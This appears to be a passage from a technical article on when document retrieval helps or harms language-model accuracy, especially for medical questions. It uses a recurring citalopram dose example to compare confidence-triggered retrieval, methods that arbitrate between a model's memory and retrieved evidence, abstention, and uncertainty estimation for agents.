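where *P(h, e)* is the probability that *h* is true and the person observes *e*, and *U(a, h)* is the value of act *a* if *h* is true. The left side is the expected value of looking first and then choosing the best act for each observation. The right side is the expected value of the best act chosen without looking. Someone who looks can still choose that same act whatever they see, so choosing the best act for each observation must do at least as well.

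Take the model that gives 60 mg a probability of 0.8 and 40 mg a probability of 0.2, and suppose it can read a page that is right 95% of the time. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected value is simply the probability of answering correctly. There are four possible cases:

| | Page gives 60 mg | Page gives 40 mg |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mg is correct | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
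| 40 mg is correct | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 |

The best answer in each column is the dose on the page. A model that gives that dose is right with probability 0.76 + 0.19 = 0.95, compared with 0.80 if it doesn't look the dose up.

If the page is right 70% of the time, the first row becomes 0.56 and 0.24, and the second becomes 0.06 and 0.14. A model that follows Bayes' rule now answers 60 mg whatever the page gives, because 0.24 is more than 0.14. It is right with probability 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80, so the page neither helps nor harms. A model that always follows the page is right with probability 0.56 + 0.14 = 0.70, so looking up the dose makes it less accurate.

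### What the argument assumes

Good's argument needs five premises:

1. The decision-maker chooses the act with the highest expected value.
2. They update by Bayes' rule and know in advance that they will.
3. Looking costs nothing, including time.
4. Looking changes neither the facts nor the available acts.
5. The decision-maker learns exactly which observation they have made.

The model that always follows the page violates the second premise. But a model can follow Bayes' rule and still lose accuracy, because the theorem guarantees an improvement only according to the decision-maker's own estimates. If the model estimates that a page is 95% reliable when it is right only 70% of the time, it will follow the page and its accuracy will fall from 80% to 70%. An underconfident model that is right 80% of the time but has a confidence of 60% will also follow this page, with the same loss of accuracy.

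If the model is overconfident, giving a confidence of 0.8 to answers that are right 60% of the time, it ignores a page that is right 70% of the time. The lookup then does no harm, but the model misses a 10-point improvement in accuracy.

Ahmed and Salow challenge the fifth premise with an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell the hand's position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the person bets on an even number and loses. If the hand is at an even position, the same reasoning leads them to bet on odd and lose. A free glance therefore always leads to a losing bet. The example depends on the disputed idea that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is.

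A more ordinary failure is to take a signal at face value, an idea Ahmed and Salow credit to earlier work by Geanakoplos. Suppose the software searches for "citalopram 60 mg" because the model first answered 60 mg. The search will favor pages that mention 60 mg, whether or not that dose is correct. A model that treats the results as a neutral sample will become more confident without good reason.

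The theorem also assumes exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under the plausible theories of how people with imprecise beliefs should decide, the theorem doesn't extend to them. A clinic might know only that a website is right between 60% and 95% of the time. If the site gives 40 mg, the probability that 40 mg is correct is between 0.27 and 0.83, and the clinic no longer has the clear best answer it had before the search.

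### Where retrieval lowered accuracy

Real searches often return irrelevant pages. Such a page has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a model that followed Bayes' rule would ignore it. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts judged two 2024 models' answers to 100 patient questions and 100 exam-style cases, and checked how the models used the 16 passages retrieved for each question.

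Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages and 1.8 relevant ones per answer. Without retrieval, 68% of its answers had no factual errors. Retrieval lowered that share by 6 points and made the answers slightly less complete. When the passages lacked a fact that the answer needed, GPT-4o included that fact 62.1% of the time, compared with 64.2% when it had no passages. The passages seem to have displaced content the model would otherwise have written, which goes against the fourth premise, because the original answer was no longer fully available.

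Kim and colleagues then filtered out irrelevant passages and used the model's first answer as a new search query. Together, these changes raised GPT-4o's accuracy on specialist questions by up to 6.6 points over its accuracy without retrieval, but gave no improvement over that baseline on three easier sets, where it already scored 86% to 93%. Searching with the model's own answer risks finding pages that merely agree with it, but the gain in relevance evidently outweighed that risk here.

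Whether retrieval helps on average depends on how much the model already knows. Let *p* be the share of questions it answers correctly from memory, *s* the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and *h* the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,s - p\,h$$

which is positive only when *p* is below *s*/(*s* + *h*). Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, report figures from which these rates can be worked out. They gave two Qwen3 models five passages for each of about 2,000 trivia questions. The passages came either from a small pool supplied with each question, which usually contained the answer, or from a search of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages.

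| Model and source | Correct from memory (*p*) | Wrong answers corrected (*s*) | Right answers spoiled (*h*) | Correct with five passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, small pool | 54.1% | 73% | 7% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 32% | 24% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 29% | 23% | 61.6% |

The rates at which the Wikipedia passages corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones were nearly the same for both models. Retrieval barely improved the smaller model's accuracy and lowered the larger one's by 6.6 points, mainly because the larger model had more right answers to lose. At these rates, retrieval lowers accuracy when a model can already answer more than about 56% of the questions correctly from memory.

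Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026), in *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*, report a similar pattern in medicine. They tested nine open models on 125 clinical exam questions in six languages. They state that retrieved evidence lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4% for models with 70 billion parameters or more, while English web search raised it by 8.2% for models under 30 billion.

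The loss is hard to find in their main results. With English web pages, average accuracy across the six languages rose from 77.1% to 78.8% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 72.9% to 77.1% for Qwen2.5 72B. Both models also improved on three other sets of English medical questions. The smallest models did tend to gain most. For example, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 48.0% to 62.7%.

The clearest losses came from searching only in the language of the question. On the Kazakh questions, Qwen2.5 72B's score fell from 57.6% to 41.6% with one search tool, and the much smaller Qwen3 8B's fell from 44.0% to 32.0%. About 22% of the Kazakh searches with this tool found nothing. When half the documents were in English, Qwen2.5 72B scored 83.2%. The quality of the documents therefore mattered at least as much as the size of the model.

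### When confidence and accuracy move apart

Retrieval can change how often a model is right without a matching change in its confidence. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured both on health claims, such as the claim that paracetamol makes COVID-19 worse. The model labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Uncertainty was the average number of labels in a conformal prediction set, which is built to contain the correct label with a target rate of 90%, so a larger set means more uncertainty.

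| Model and task | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents | Set size without documents | Set size with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, health claims | 45% | 54% | 2.62 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scientific claims | 45% | 70% | 2.59 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, health claims | 46% | 41% | 2.74 | 2.61 |

On scientific claims, the 8B model became both more accurate and more certain. On health claims, it became more accurate but no more certain. The 3B model became less accurate on health claims and slightly more certain. A clinic that monitored only confidence would have missed the 8B model's improvement on health claims and might have mistaken the 3B model's decline for an improvement.

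Caution is useful only if it is greater where a model is more likely to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues treat the 8B model's large sets as suitable caution for a high-stakes field, but with documents, the sets averaged 2.59 options for claims the model had judged correctly from memory and 2.69 for the others. Documents made 12% of its right answers from memory wrong and corrected 27% of its wrong ones, and set size would have been little help in telling the right answers from memory apart from the wrong ones.

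Irrelevant documents should not make a model more certain. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested this on 2,206 medical exam questions, measuring confidence as the probability of the chosen option. They gave models an explanation of the correct answer, three unrelated documents, or a mixture.

Adding three unrelated documents left Llama 2 70B's average confidence in wrong answers at 0.38, as one would hope. For Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, unrelated documents raised it from 0.51 to 0.80. These averages may cover different questions, because adding documents can change which answers are wrong. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that unrelated documents rarely raise confidence, which fits most of their models but not Phi-3.5. A system that accepted Phi-3.5's answers above a confidence of 0.75 could let through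 many errors simply because it had added text to the prompt.

### Looking up only when the model is unsure

A system can avoid some harmful or wasteful lookups by retrieving only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model's confidence is *p* and the page is right with probability *r*. If the model weighs the page correctly, looking raises its chance of being right by *r* − *p* when the page is more reliable than its memory, and by nothing otherwise. If a wrong answer costs *C* and a lookup costs *L*, the system should look when (*r* − *p*)*C* is greater than *L*, that is, when

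$$p < r - \frac{L}{C}$$

For example, if a wrong dose is 20 times as bad as the delay from a lookup, *L*/*C* is 0.05. If the page is 95% likely to be correct, the system should look up the dose whenever its confidence is below 0.90, so a model that is 80% confident in 60 mg should fetch the page. If the page is 70% likely to be correct, the threshold is 0.65 and the same model should answer from memory.

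The rule is more complicated for models that weigh evidence badly, because retrieval can then spoil a right answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general condition that retrieval is useful when it removes more uncertainty than it adds. In practice, most systems use a simpler test. The one in *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) works roughly as follows:

1. The model answers without documents.
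2. The software computes the answer's uncertainty, which is the logarithm of its perplexity.
3. If the uncertainty is no greater than a chosen cut-off, the system returns the answer.
4. Otherwise, it retrieves documents and the model answers again.

Other systems retrieve documents when the subject is obscure, when the model's internal activations indicate uncertainty, or when the model writes a special token it has learned to use to request them.

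An overconfident model skips the lookups that would help most. Suppose it looks up a question only when its confidence is below 0.90, and the retrieved page is right 95% of the time. On one group of questions, its stated confidence is 0.85 and it is right 85% of the time, so it looks these up and gains 10 points of accuracy. On a second group, its stated confidence is 0.97 but it is right only half the time, perhaps because it learned from old drug labels. It answers these from memory and misses a gain of 45 points.

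### Tests against always retrieving

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested such triggers on three sets of 500 medical questions. The main model was Qwen2.5 32B, and its confidence score was the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely options.

| Question set | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval every time | AUROC of confidence |
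|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| Broader health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| Specialist | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Confidence was informative on the two question sets where retrieval made little difference, but no better than chance on the specialist questions, where retrieval added 11.2 points. On 200 of the specialist questions, always retrieving scored 27.0% and retrieving at random scored 19.4%. Using confidence to decide when to retrieve scored between 17.5% and 19.0% across the five confidence scores tested.

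The size of that gap depends on the threshold. The best threshold She and colleagues found on all 500 specialist questions sent every question to retrieval, so the result was the same 26.0% as always retrieving. The AUROC for the same confidence score also varies between their analyses, from 0.39 to 0.51, but the score would not be a useful trigger at any of these values.

They conclude that the model's confidence contains no usable signal on specialist questions, so the problem is more than miscalibration. They are right that confidence could not rank correct answers above wrong ones. The questions had ten options, so many of the model's few correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which no confidence score could identify. But the system could decide when to retrieve evidence without identifying them. A calibrated model would have given nearly all its answers a confidence of about 0.15,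 and any sensible threshold would have sent them all to retrieval. A clinic would need specialist questions with checked answers to correct the confidence level this way.

Newer and larger models had some of the same trouble. She and colleagues asked five of them, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, to state their confidence on 200 questions from each set. On the specialist questions, their accuracy without retrieval ranged from 30.5% to 57.5%, and the AUROC ranged from 0.408 to 0.614. On the licensing-exam questions, three of the five had an AUROC above 0.8, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.542. (It got just eight of those questions wrong, so that last figure is very uncertain.)

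She and her colleagues recommend always retrieving documents when nobody has checked the model's calibration on the kind of question it will face. This is sensible if the documents help on average, but theirs, which came from the licensing exam's training questions, slightly lowered accuracy on the health and biology questions.

Training may make a model's signals for when to retrieve more reliable. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained models either to state a calibrated confidence or to write a marker when uncertain. On 500 questions from each of five datasets, using either signal to decide when to retrieve worked better than never retrieving or always retrieving. Prompting the untrained model for the same signals worked poorly.

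A trigger should also beat simpler ways of reducing retrieval, such as reading one passage for every question instead of five, or retrieving for a random half of the questions. Dong and colleagues made this comparison on general-knowledge questions and web queries, keeping the average number of passages per question the same. At an average of half a passage per question, retrieving for the least confident answers beat the best simple policy in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. At an average of one passage or more, the trigger had a substantial advantage only in some of the settings that used the Wikipedia search, where retrieval often turned right answers into wrong ones. Confidence helped identify which questions needed a first passage, but it was little better than chance at identifying which needed five rather than one.

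The trigger also adds delay, because the model must answer every question from memory before the system can decide whether to retrieve. Dong and colleagues found that this first attempt took nearly as long as answering with one passage, so the trigger saves time only if it skips retrieval for most questions. A clinic with a reliable collection of current drug labels would want to look up nearly every dose, so fetching the label straight away would usually be faster and safer.

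## Systems that arbitrate between memory and retrieved evidence

Once a system has retrieved a page, it may have to choose between two answers, such as 60 mg for citalopram from the model's memory and 40 mg from the label. ClashEval's correction picked one by comparing the probabilities of the finished answers. Other systems adjust the probabilities while the model writes, compare several separate answers, or measure how much an answer depends on the search. A more radical option is to train the model to remember less.

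Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, measured how often there is something to arbitrate. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 1,000 general and biomedical questions, with and without ten passages from Google Search. In 19.2% of cases, exactly one of the two answers was right. The closed-book answer was the right one in 47.4% of these conflicts and the answer with documents in 52.6%. (Cases where the answers differed and both were wrong don't count, so disagreement was probably more common than 19.2%.)

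Retrieval raised overall accuracy only from 54.5% to 55.5%, but a system that always chose correctly between memory and the documents would have reached about 64.6%. When the two conflicted, each was right about equally often overall, but that average covers very different questions. On the biomedical set, documents raised accuracy from 50.4% to 58.0%, so they must have been right in more of the conflicts than memory was.

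### Contrasting probabilities with and without the document

Context-aware decoding, a method from *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), runs the model twice for every token, once with the document and once without. It then favors tokens that the document made more probable:

$$q(y) \propto p_{\text{doc}}(y)\left[\frac{p_{\text{doc}}(y)}{p_{\text{mem}}(y)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

Here $p_{\text{doc}}$ is the token's probability with the document and $p_{\text{mem}}$ is its probability without it. The weight α controls how strongly the method favors the document, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

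Suppose the model gives 40 mg a probability of 0.2 from memory and 0.6 after reading the label, and assigns the remaining probability to 60 mg in each case. With α = 1, the score for 40 mg is 0.6 × (0.6/0.2) = 1.8 and the score for 60 mg is 0.4 × (0.4/0.8) = 0.2. Normalizing these scores gives 40 mg a probability of 0.9.

If the model's probabilities were coherent beliefs, ordinary decoding would already follow Bayes' rule. The label moves the odds of 40 mg from 0.25 to 1.5, a likelihood ratio of 6. Setting α to 1 applies that ratio twice, giving odds of 0.25 × 6 × 6 = 9. This amplifies the evidence, the opposite of shrinking it with an exponent below one, and makes sense only if the model gives documents too little weight.

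The extra run adds little computation because it leaves out the document. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) treats the computation per token as proportional to the length of the document plus twice the combined length of the question and the answer so far. With a 1,000-token document and a combined 100 tokens of question and answer, that is 9% more than ordinary decoding.

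A fixed α pushes equally hard whether or not memory and document disagree. AdaCAD, an adaptive version, instead sets α at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y p_{\text{doc}}(y)\log_2\frac{p_{\text{doc}}(y)}{m(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y p_{\text{mem}}(y)\log_2\frac{p_{\text{mem}}(y)}{m(y)}$$

where *m* is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. In the citalopram example it is about 0.12, which gives 40 mg a probability of 0.65. Another version, CoCoA, also considers how concentrated each distribution is. A third, DVD, handles several documents and, according to *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), gives more influence to those it estimates to be useful for the next token.

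The divergence measures how much two distributions differ, but not which of them is right. If the doses were swapped, so that the model correctly remembered 40 mg and the page was the old label listing 60 mg, the divergence would be the same. AdaCAD would again set α to 0.12 and push toward 60 mg, the wrong dose.

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, confirmed this by asking the same general-knowledge questions with correct facts and with wrong ones. With wrong facts, AdaCAD's weight for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.375 when the model's closed-book answer was right and 0.367 when it wasn't. On questions Llama could answer from memory, wrong facts produced a wrong answer 20% of the time with ordinary prompting, 48% with a fixed α and 70% with AdaCAD. But with correct facts, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method they tested.

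To do well in both situations, a method must also be able to shift weight toward memory. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the model's largest token probability with and without the document. If it is higher with the document, their method pushes past the document's distribution, as AdaCAD does; if it is higher without, the method moves back toward memory, by an amount set by the same measure of divergence. In the citalopram example, the model's top probability is 0.8 from memory and 0.6 with the label, so the method moves toward memory and the probability of 40 mg falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

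The tests used four small models and general facts. When only the model's memory was right, ordinary decoding gave the right answer 1% to 5% of the time, the four older contrastive methods never exceeded 3.5%, and the new method reached 16% to 33%. When only the retrieved document was right, the new method raised accuracy by 15.5 points for Llama 3 8B but lowered it by 2 to 4 points for each of the other three models.

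That is progress, but the method still lost at least two-thirds of the correct memories. If a model has firmly memorized the old citalopram dose, the method would also steer it away from the correct page. It needs token probabilities, so it can't run on closed models that return only text.

### Separate answers and a verdict

Other systems ask the model to write down what it knows before they produce an answer, because a model that reads a page first tends to repeat it. Pham and Tran gave models wrong facts alongside questions that each model could answer from memory, with a prompt that allowed them to use their own knowledge. Qwen3.5-35B answered only 8% of these questions correctly, but 67% when it first had to write notes on what it knew about the supplied facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the notes raised the figure from 12% to 32%.

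Wang and colleagues' system has the model write a short passage from memory, adds it to the retrieved passages and labels each passage with its source. The model then groups passages that agree, proposes an answer for each group and picks the answer it rates most reliable. When memory and the retrieved passages conflicted, the system chose the right side about 80% of the time, and it raised Claude's overall accuracy to 61.7%.

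Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *CLEAR*, developed a more elaborate version for medicine:

1. The model answers the question three times: from memory, with 16 passages from a fixed collection of PubMed records, textbooks and Wikipedia, and with eight documents from a web search.
2. It rates each web document as high, medium or low quality, based on authority, date and type of content.
3. A verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads all the answers and evidence. It chooses a preliminary answer and one of five routes: accept a consensus, keep the memory answer, keep the answer from the fixed collection, accept the web answer, or search for more evidence.
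4. If the verifier wants to accept a web answer that conflicts with the others, an override guard steps in. It rejects the change unless at least one web document is of high quality and a follow-up search on the disputed point clearly supports the web answer.
5. If the verifier wants to keep an answer shared by memory and the fixed collection, but the web answer differs, a challenge audit can reopen the case. This takes one high-quality or two medium-quality documents, plus clear support from a follow-up search.
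6. If the verifier asked for more evidence, the system runs a follow-up search aimed at the disagreement, then repeats the verdict and the checks.

Suppose a model's memory and an old textbook both give a dose of 60 mg for citalopram, but a web search finds an FDA page that gives 40 mg. Because the FDA is a high-quality source, the system can search again and switch to 40 mg. If the web search finds the correct dose only on a blog, the system keeps 60 mg as its answer.

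This caution protects against bad web pages, but it can lead the system to count the same evidence twice, because the model probably learned from many of the textbooks and papers in the fixed collection. In the example, a single outdated recommendation makes 60 mg the default.

The verifier also outputs a confidence score, which Wang, Zhao and Chen say they don't treat as a calibrated probability. CLEAR therefore weighs sources by the model's rating of their quality, without measuring how often such sources are right. A clinic could measure this by checking how often each route leads to a correct answer.

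### How much CLEAR improves answers

The table shows results for a small open model, Qwen-3.5-9B, and for OpenAI's o3-mini. NEJM-QA consists of specialist board exam questions. In MedRBench, models give diagnoses and treatments for published cases. HealthBench Hard contains difficult health conversations, and a grader marks the models' replies against doctors' criteria. All scores are out of 100.

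| Test and model | Memory only | Best standard retrieval | CLEAR, main version | CLEAR, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM-QA, Qwen-3.5-9B | 66.6 | 66.9 | 73.7 | 78.2 |
| MedRBench, Qwen-3.5-9B | 61.1 | 58.2 | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| NEJM-QA, o3-mini | 84.1 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| MedRBench, o3-mini | 71.3 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 82.4 |
| Licensing exam, o3-mini | 92.4 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| HealthBench Hard, o3-mini | 33.3 | 30.5 | 24.2 | 33.3 |

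CLEAR's headline gains with Qwen over the best alternative are 11.30 points on NEJM-QA and 13.69 on MedRBench. The NEJM-QA figure comes from the best of three versions, which plans and repeats its searches; the main version gained 6.87 points. CLEAR added a point or less where o3-mini already did well from memory, and the main version lowered o3-mini's score on HealthBench Hard by 9 points. On that benchmark, the version with repeated searches matched the memory-only score to four decimal places for both models. It probably returned the memory answers unchanged, so the matching scores are poor evidence that it used the documents more selectively.

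The MedRBench gains are weak evidence that the system would help as much with new patients. When Wang, Zhao and Chen checked the search results, they found that the system had retrieved the case report a question was based on for 60% to 78% of the items, depending on the model and task. They regard this as what a good search engine should do, and the reports didn't contain the benchmark's questions and answers. But a new patient has no published case report to find. In the same check, they found no source documents for NEJM-QA, so those gains are more convincing.

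The gains may still depend on the search tool. With GPT-4o running the web searches, as in the main tests, the main version raised Qwen's accuracy from 64.3% to 75.4% on the 126 internal medicine questions in NEJM-QA. With Tavily, another search service, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.6%, a gain of five questions.

Arbitration seems to prevent some of the harm from bad searches. Across three multiple-choice sets, o3-mini scored 87.5% from memory, 83.2% with web documents alone and 88.3% with CLEAR. For Qwen, the follow-up searches raised the combined score on the same sets by 0.9 points, or about 22 questions. The system ran 123 of these searches and revised its answer after only 12, so at least ten of the extra correct answers must have come from searches that confirmed an answer, or from variation between runs.

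### Telling the system how often documents are right

Pham and Tran's own system comes closest to the calculation that Bayes' rule asks for. In a conflict where either the document or memory is right, they write the odds as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{document right} \mid E)}{P(\text{memory right} \mid E)} = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{doc}}}{\rho_{\text{mem}}} + \log\frac{P(E \mid \text{document right})}{P(E \mid \text{memory right})}$$

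The two ρ terms are the shares of conflicts in which each source is right, and *E* is everything the system observes about this conflict. With Wang and colleagues' figures, the starting odds are 52.6/47.4 = 1.11, so the decision depends almost entirely on *E*. If a clinic's guidelines are right in 95% of such conflicts and memory in the other 5%, the starting odds are 95/5 = 19.

The divergence that AdaCAD uses adds nothing to the last term, because it is about equally large whichever source is right. The system looks for better evidence as follows:

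1. The model writes notes on what it knows about each fact in the document, in six separate runs.
2. A small trained network gives each note a confidence, based partly on how many runs produced it.
3. The model reads the question, the document and the notes, and states what the document supports, what it knows itself and how the two relate.
4. A trained selector gives each candidate answer a probability and adjusts those from the document for how reliable documents are where the system is in use.
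5. The system gives the best answer if its probability exceeds one half, and otherwise declines.

Suppose the selector gives the label's 40 mg a probability of 0.40. It learned from data in which only 25% of documents were right, but 95% of the clinic's documents are right. The adjustment multiplies the odds by 19/0.333 = 57, and the probability of 40 mg rises to 0.97.

Pham and Tran scored systems by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On their own questions, their system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B, against 29.4 for the best alternative. Its advantage disappeared when nearly all the documents were right, because it is then hard to do better than following them. In these tests, they gave the system the true share of right documents, which a clinic would have to estimate.

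The calibration did not carry over to new material. On ClashEval, the selector gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the system scored −29.1, compared with −9.5 for a method that ignored the document and declined 62% of the questions. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's memory was usually wrong, the system did worse than a model that just read the document. The system's formula is sound, but a clinic would have to retrain the selector on its own questions before trusting the probabilities.

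### Confidence that covers the search

An agent may search several times before it answers, and an early search that finds the wrong page can mislead every later step. Sampling only the final answer misses this, because every sample starts from the same documents. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, propose a method that disturbs the search itself:

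1. Run the system once and keep its answer.
2. Choose one of three changes at random. The model can reword a search, treat what it has found so far as unhelpful and search again, or check its final answer against a summary of the documents.
3. Apply the change at a random step (the check always comes at the end) and let the system continue to a new answer.
4. Repeat this ten times. The confidence is the share of new answers that match the original.

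If seven of ten disturbed runs still give 40 mg, the confidence is 0.7. The disturbed runs retrieved about 25 different documents per question, compared with 15 for runs restarted from scratch.

Soudani and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 7B in five search-and-reason systems, on three sets of 500 general questions. Its average AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.767 for P(True), the best of the existing methods. Semantic entropy, which worked best in Testoni and Calixto's closed-book medical tests, averaged only 0.575. The new method needed about three disturbed runs to match the older methods with ten.

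They also had the systems decline to answer when confidence was too low. The systems handled 80.3% of questions properly, either answering correctly or declining when they would have been wrong, compared with 75.4% for the best alternative. None of the questions was medical. Also, if every search for citalopram leads to a copy of the old label, all ten runs will agree on the outdated figure of 60 mg.

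*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) describes a method for questions about images that avoids repeated runs by keeping the model's answer fixed. The method calculates the probability of that answer with all the material, without the retrieved text, without the image, and without either. A small trained model then combines the four sets of probabilities into one score. If "40 mg" has a probability of 0.9 with a drug label and 0.2 without it, the answer depends on the label and is only as reliable as the label. The average AUROC was 0.88, but a scorer trained on one model didn't always work well on another.

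### Training a model to remember less

Unlike these systems, *Knowledgeless Language Models* avoids the need for arbitration. If a model remembers no dose, it has nothing to weigh against the retrieved one. Before training, the software replaces names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as "PERSON184", so the model learns how sentences work without learning facts about those entities. It makes the same replacement in each question and document, then restores the names in the answer.

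Without a document, these models did little better than guessing. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 44.9% of one set of general questions correctly, compared with 35.7% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. It also declined to answer more often (19% versus 11%). On a fact-checking test, it clearly outperformed the ordinary model even when the search had missed the key passage. Other ways of corrupting the training text helped only slightly, so removing names seems to be responsible for the improvement.

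There is a good case in medicine for models that don't store facts such as doses. Such a model can't favor an outdated dose from memory over a retrieved one, and updating it means replacing a document. But it also can't detect that a document is wrong. Given the old citalopram label, it would answer 60 mg, because nothing in its weights would contradict the label. In Wang and colleagues' sample, only the model's memory was right on about 9% of all questions, and a model without that memory would need better documents or better reading to make up the loss.

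The tests also don't show whether the method would work in medicine. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models, and the researchers trained each model further on examples from every test. The method keeps numbers, but it is unclear how reliably it would replace the names of drugs and diseases. Replacing them might also remove background that a reader needs, such as which drugs are antidepressants. A model like this could be a good reader for a clinic with a small, well-maintained set of labels, but in open web search it would remove one of the few defences against a bad page.

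### Refusal as a third outcome

A system can also decline to choose between memory and the document. If it gives 40 mg a probability of 0.55 and 60 mg a probability of 0.45 after weighing the evidence, it should pass the question to a pharmacist. CLEAR can't do this, because all five of its routes end in an answer, even when the conflict is unresolved. In Pham and Tran's tests, declining whenever no answer had a probability above one half always scored better than answering every question. That threshold assumes that the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. A question about a dose would need a higher threshold, because a wrong answer should carry a larger penalty.

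Models that can refuse to answer often do so because the retrieved passages are irrelevant, which should not stop them from giving an answer they know. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B simple factual questions with different mixtures of useful and irrelevant passages. When all ten passages were irrelevant, the models refused many more questions that they could answer correctly from memory.

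The models' confidence in the answers they did give also became less reliable. For Llama, the Brier score of agreement between samples was 0.127 without passages and 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones. With one useful passage among the ten, it was 0.026, which is close to perfect. Agreement is therefore a much better guide to whether an answer is correct when the search has found something useful, but the system can't assume that it has.

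The effect of training on refusal depends on the method. One common method, which teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong, increased unnecessary refusals. Another method reduced them by adding useful and irrelevant passages to the training examples and teaching the model to refuse only if neither its memory nor the passages contain the answer. However, Zhou and colleagues found that better refusals didn't always come with better calibration or accuracy.

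They therefore added a separate check that chooses whether to answer with the passages, answer without them or decline, based on the model's uncertainty and how that uncertainty changes when the passages are added. In the citalopram example, if the retrieved page is irrelevant, the system should use the dose it remembers, provided that dose is reliable enough. The system has more reason to decline when a credible page contradicts the remembered dose, and it should then show the pharmacist both doses and their sources.

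## How tools change an agent's confidence

Most of the systems described so far follow a fixed plan, whereas an agent chooses each step as it goes. If a user asks how many citalopram tablets a patient may take, an agent might search for the maximum dose, ask the patient's age, search again because the patient is 67, and calculate the number of tablets before it answers. A confidence score for the answer has to allow for mistakes at each of these steps.

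Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, call the record of such a run a trajectory. It contains the agent's actions (searches, questions, calculations), the observations that come back, and the state of the environment, which includes the conversation so far and any database the agent can change. They distinguish uncertainty about a single turn from uncertainty about the whole trajectory. With entropy as the measure, and in simplified notation, the total is

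$$H(\text{trajectory}) = H(\text{question}) + \sum_i \big[H(a_i \mid h_{i-1}) + H(o_i \mid a_i, h_{i-1})\big]$$

where $a_i$ is the agent's action at turn *i*, $o_i$ is what comes back, and $h_{i-1}$ is everything that happened before. The last term is uncertainty about what the tools and the patient will return, which a model's own token probabilities don't measure.

High total entropy doesn't mean the agent will probably fail. If an agent is equally likely to search the FDA's site or the manufacturer's, that choice adds one bit, even though both searches lead to the same drug label.

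### From single steps to the whole task

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is about 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100.

Errors are seldom independent, however. Suppose an agent has to find the maximum dose of citalopram and a list of drugs that interact with it, and gets each right 80% of the time. The probability that both are right is

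$$P(\text{both right}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With independent steps it is 0.64. If both facts come from one page that is either current or outdated, ρ is 1 and the probability is 0.80. A confidence of 0.8 in each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so the step confidences alone can't give the probability for the whole task.

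*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* proves this point with a similar example and gives the correct calculation, which is to multiply together each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. This assumes that an agent can't repair a failed step. The survey also measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores in up to 50 steps. For Qwen3.5 9B, multiplying the average accuracy of the steps gave a 14% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake, but the measured rate was 27%.

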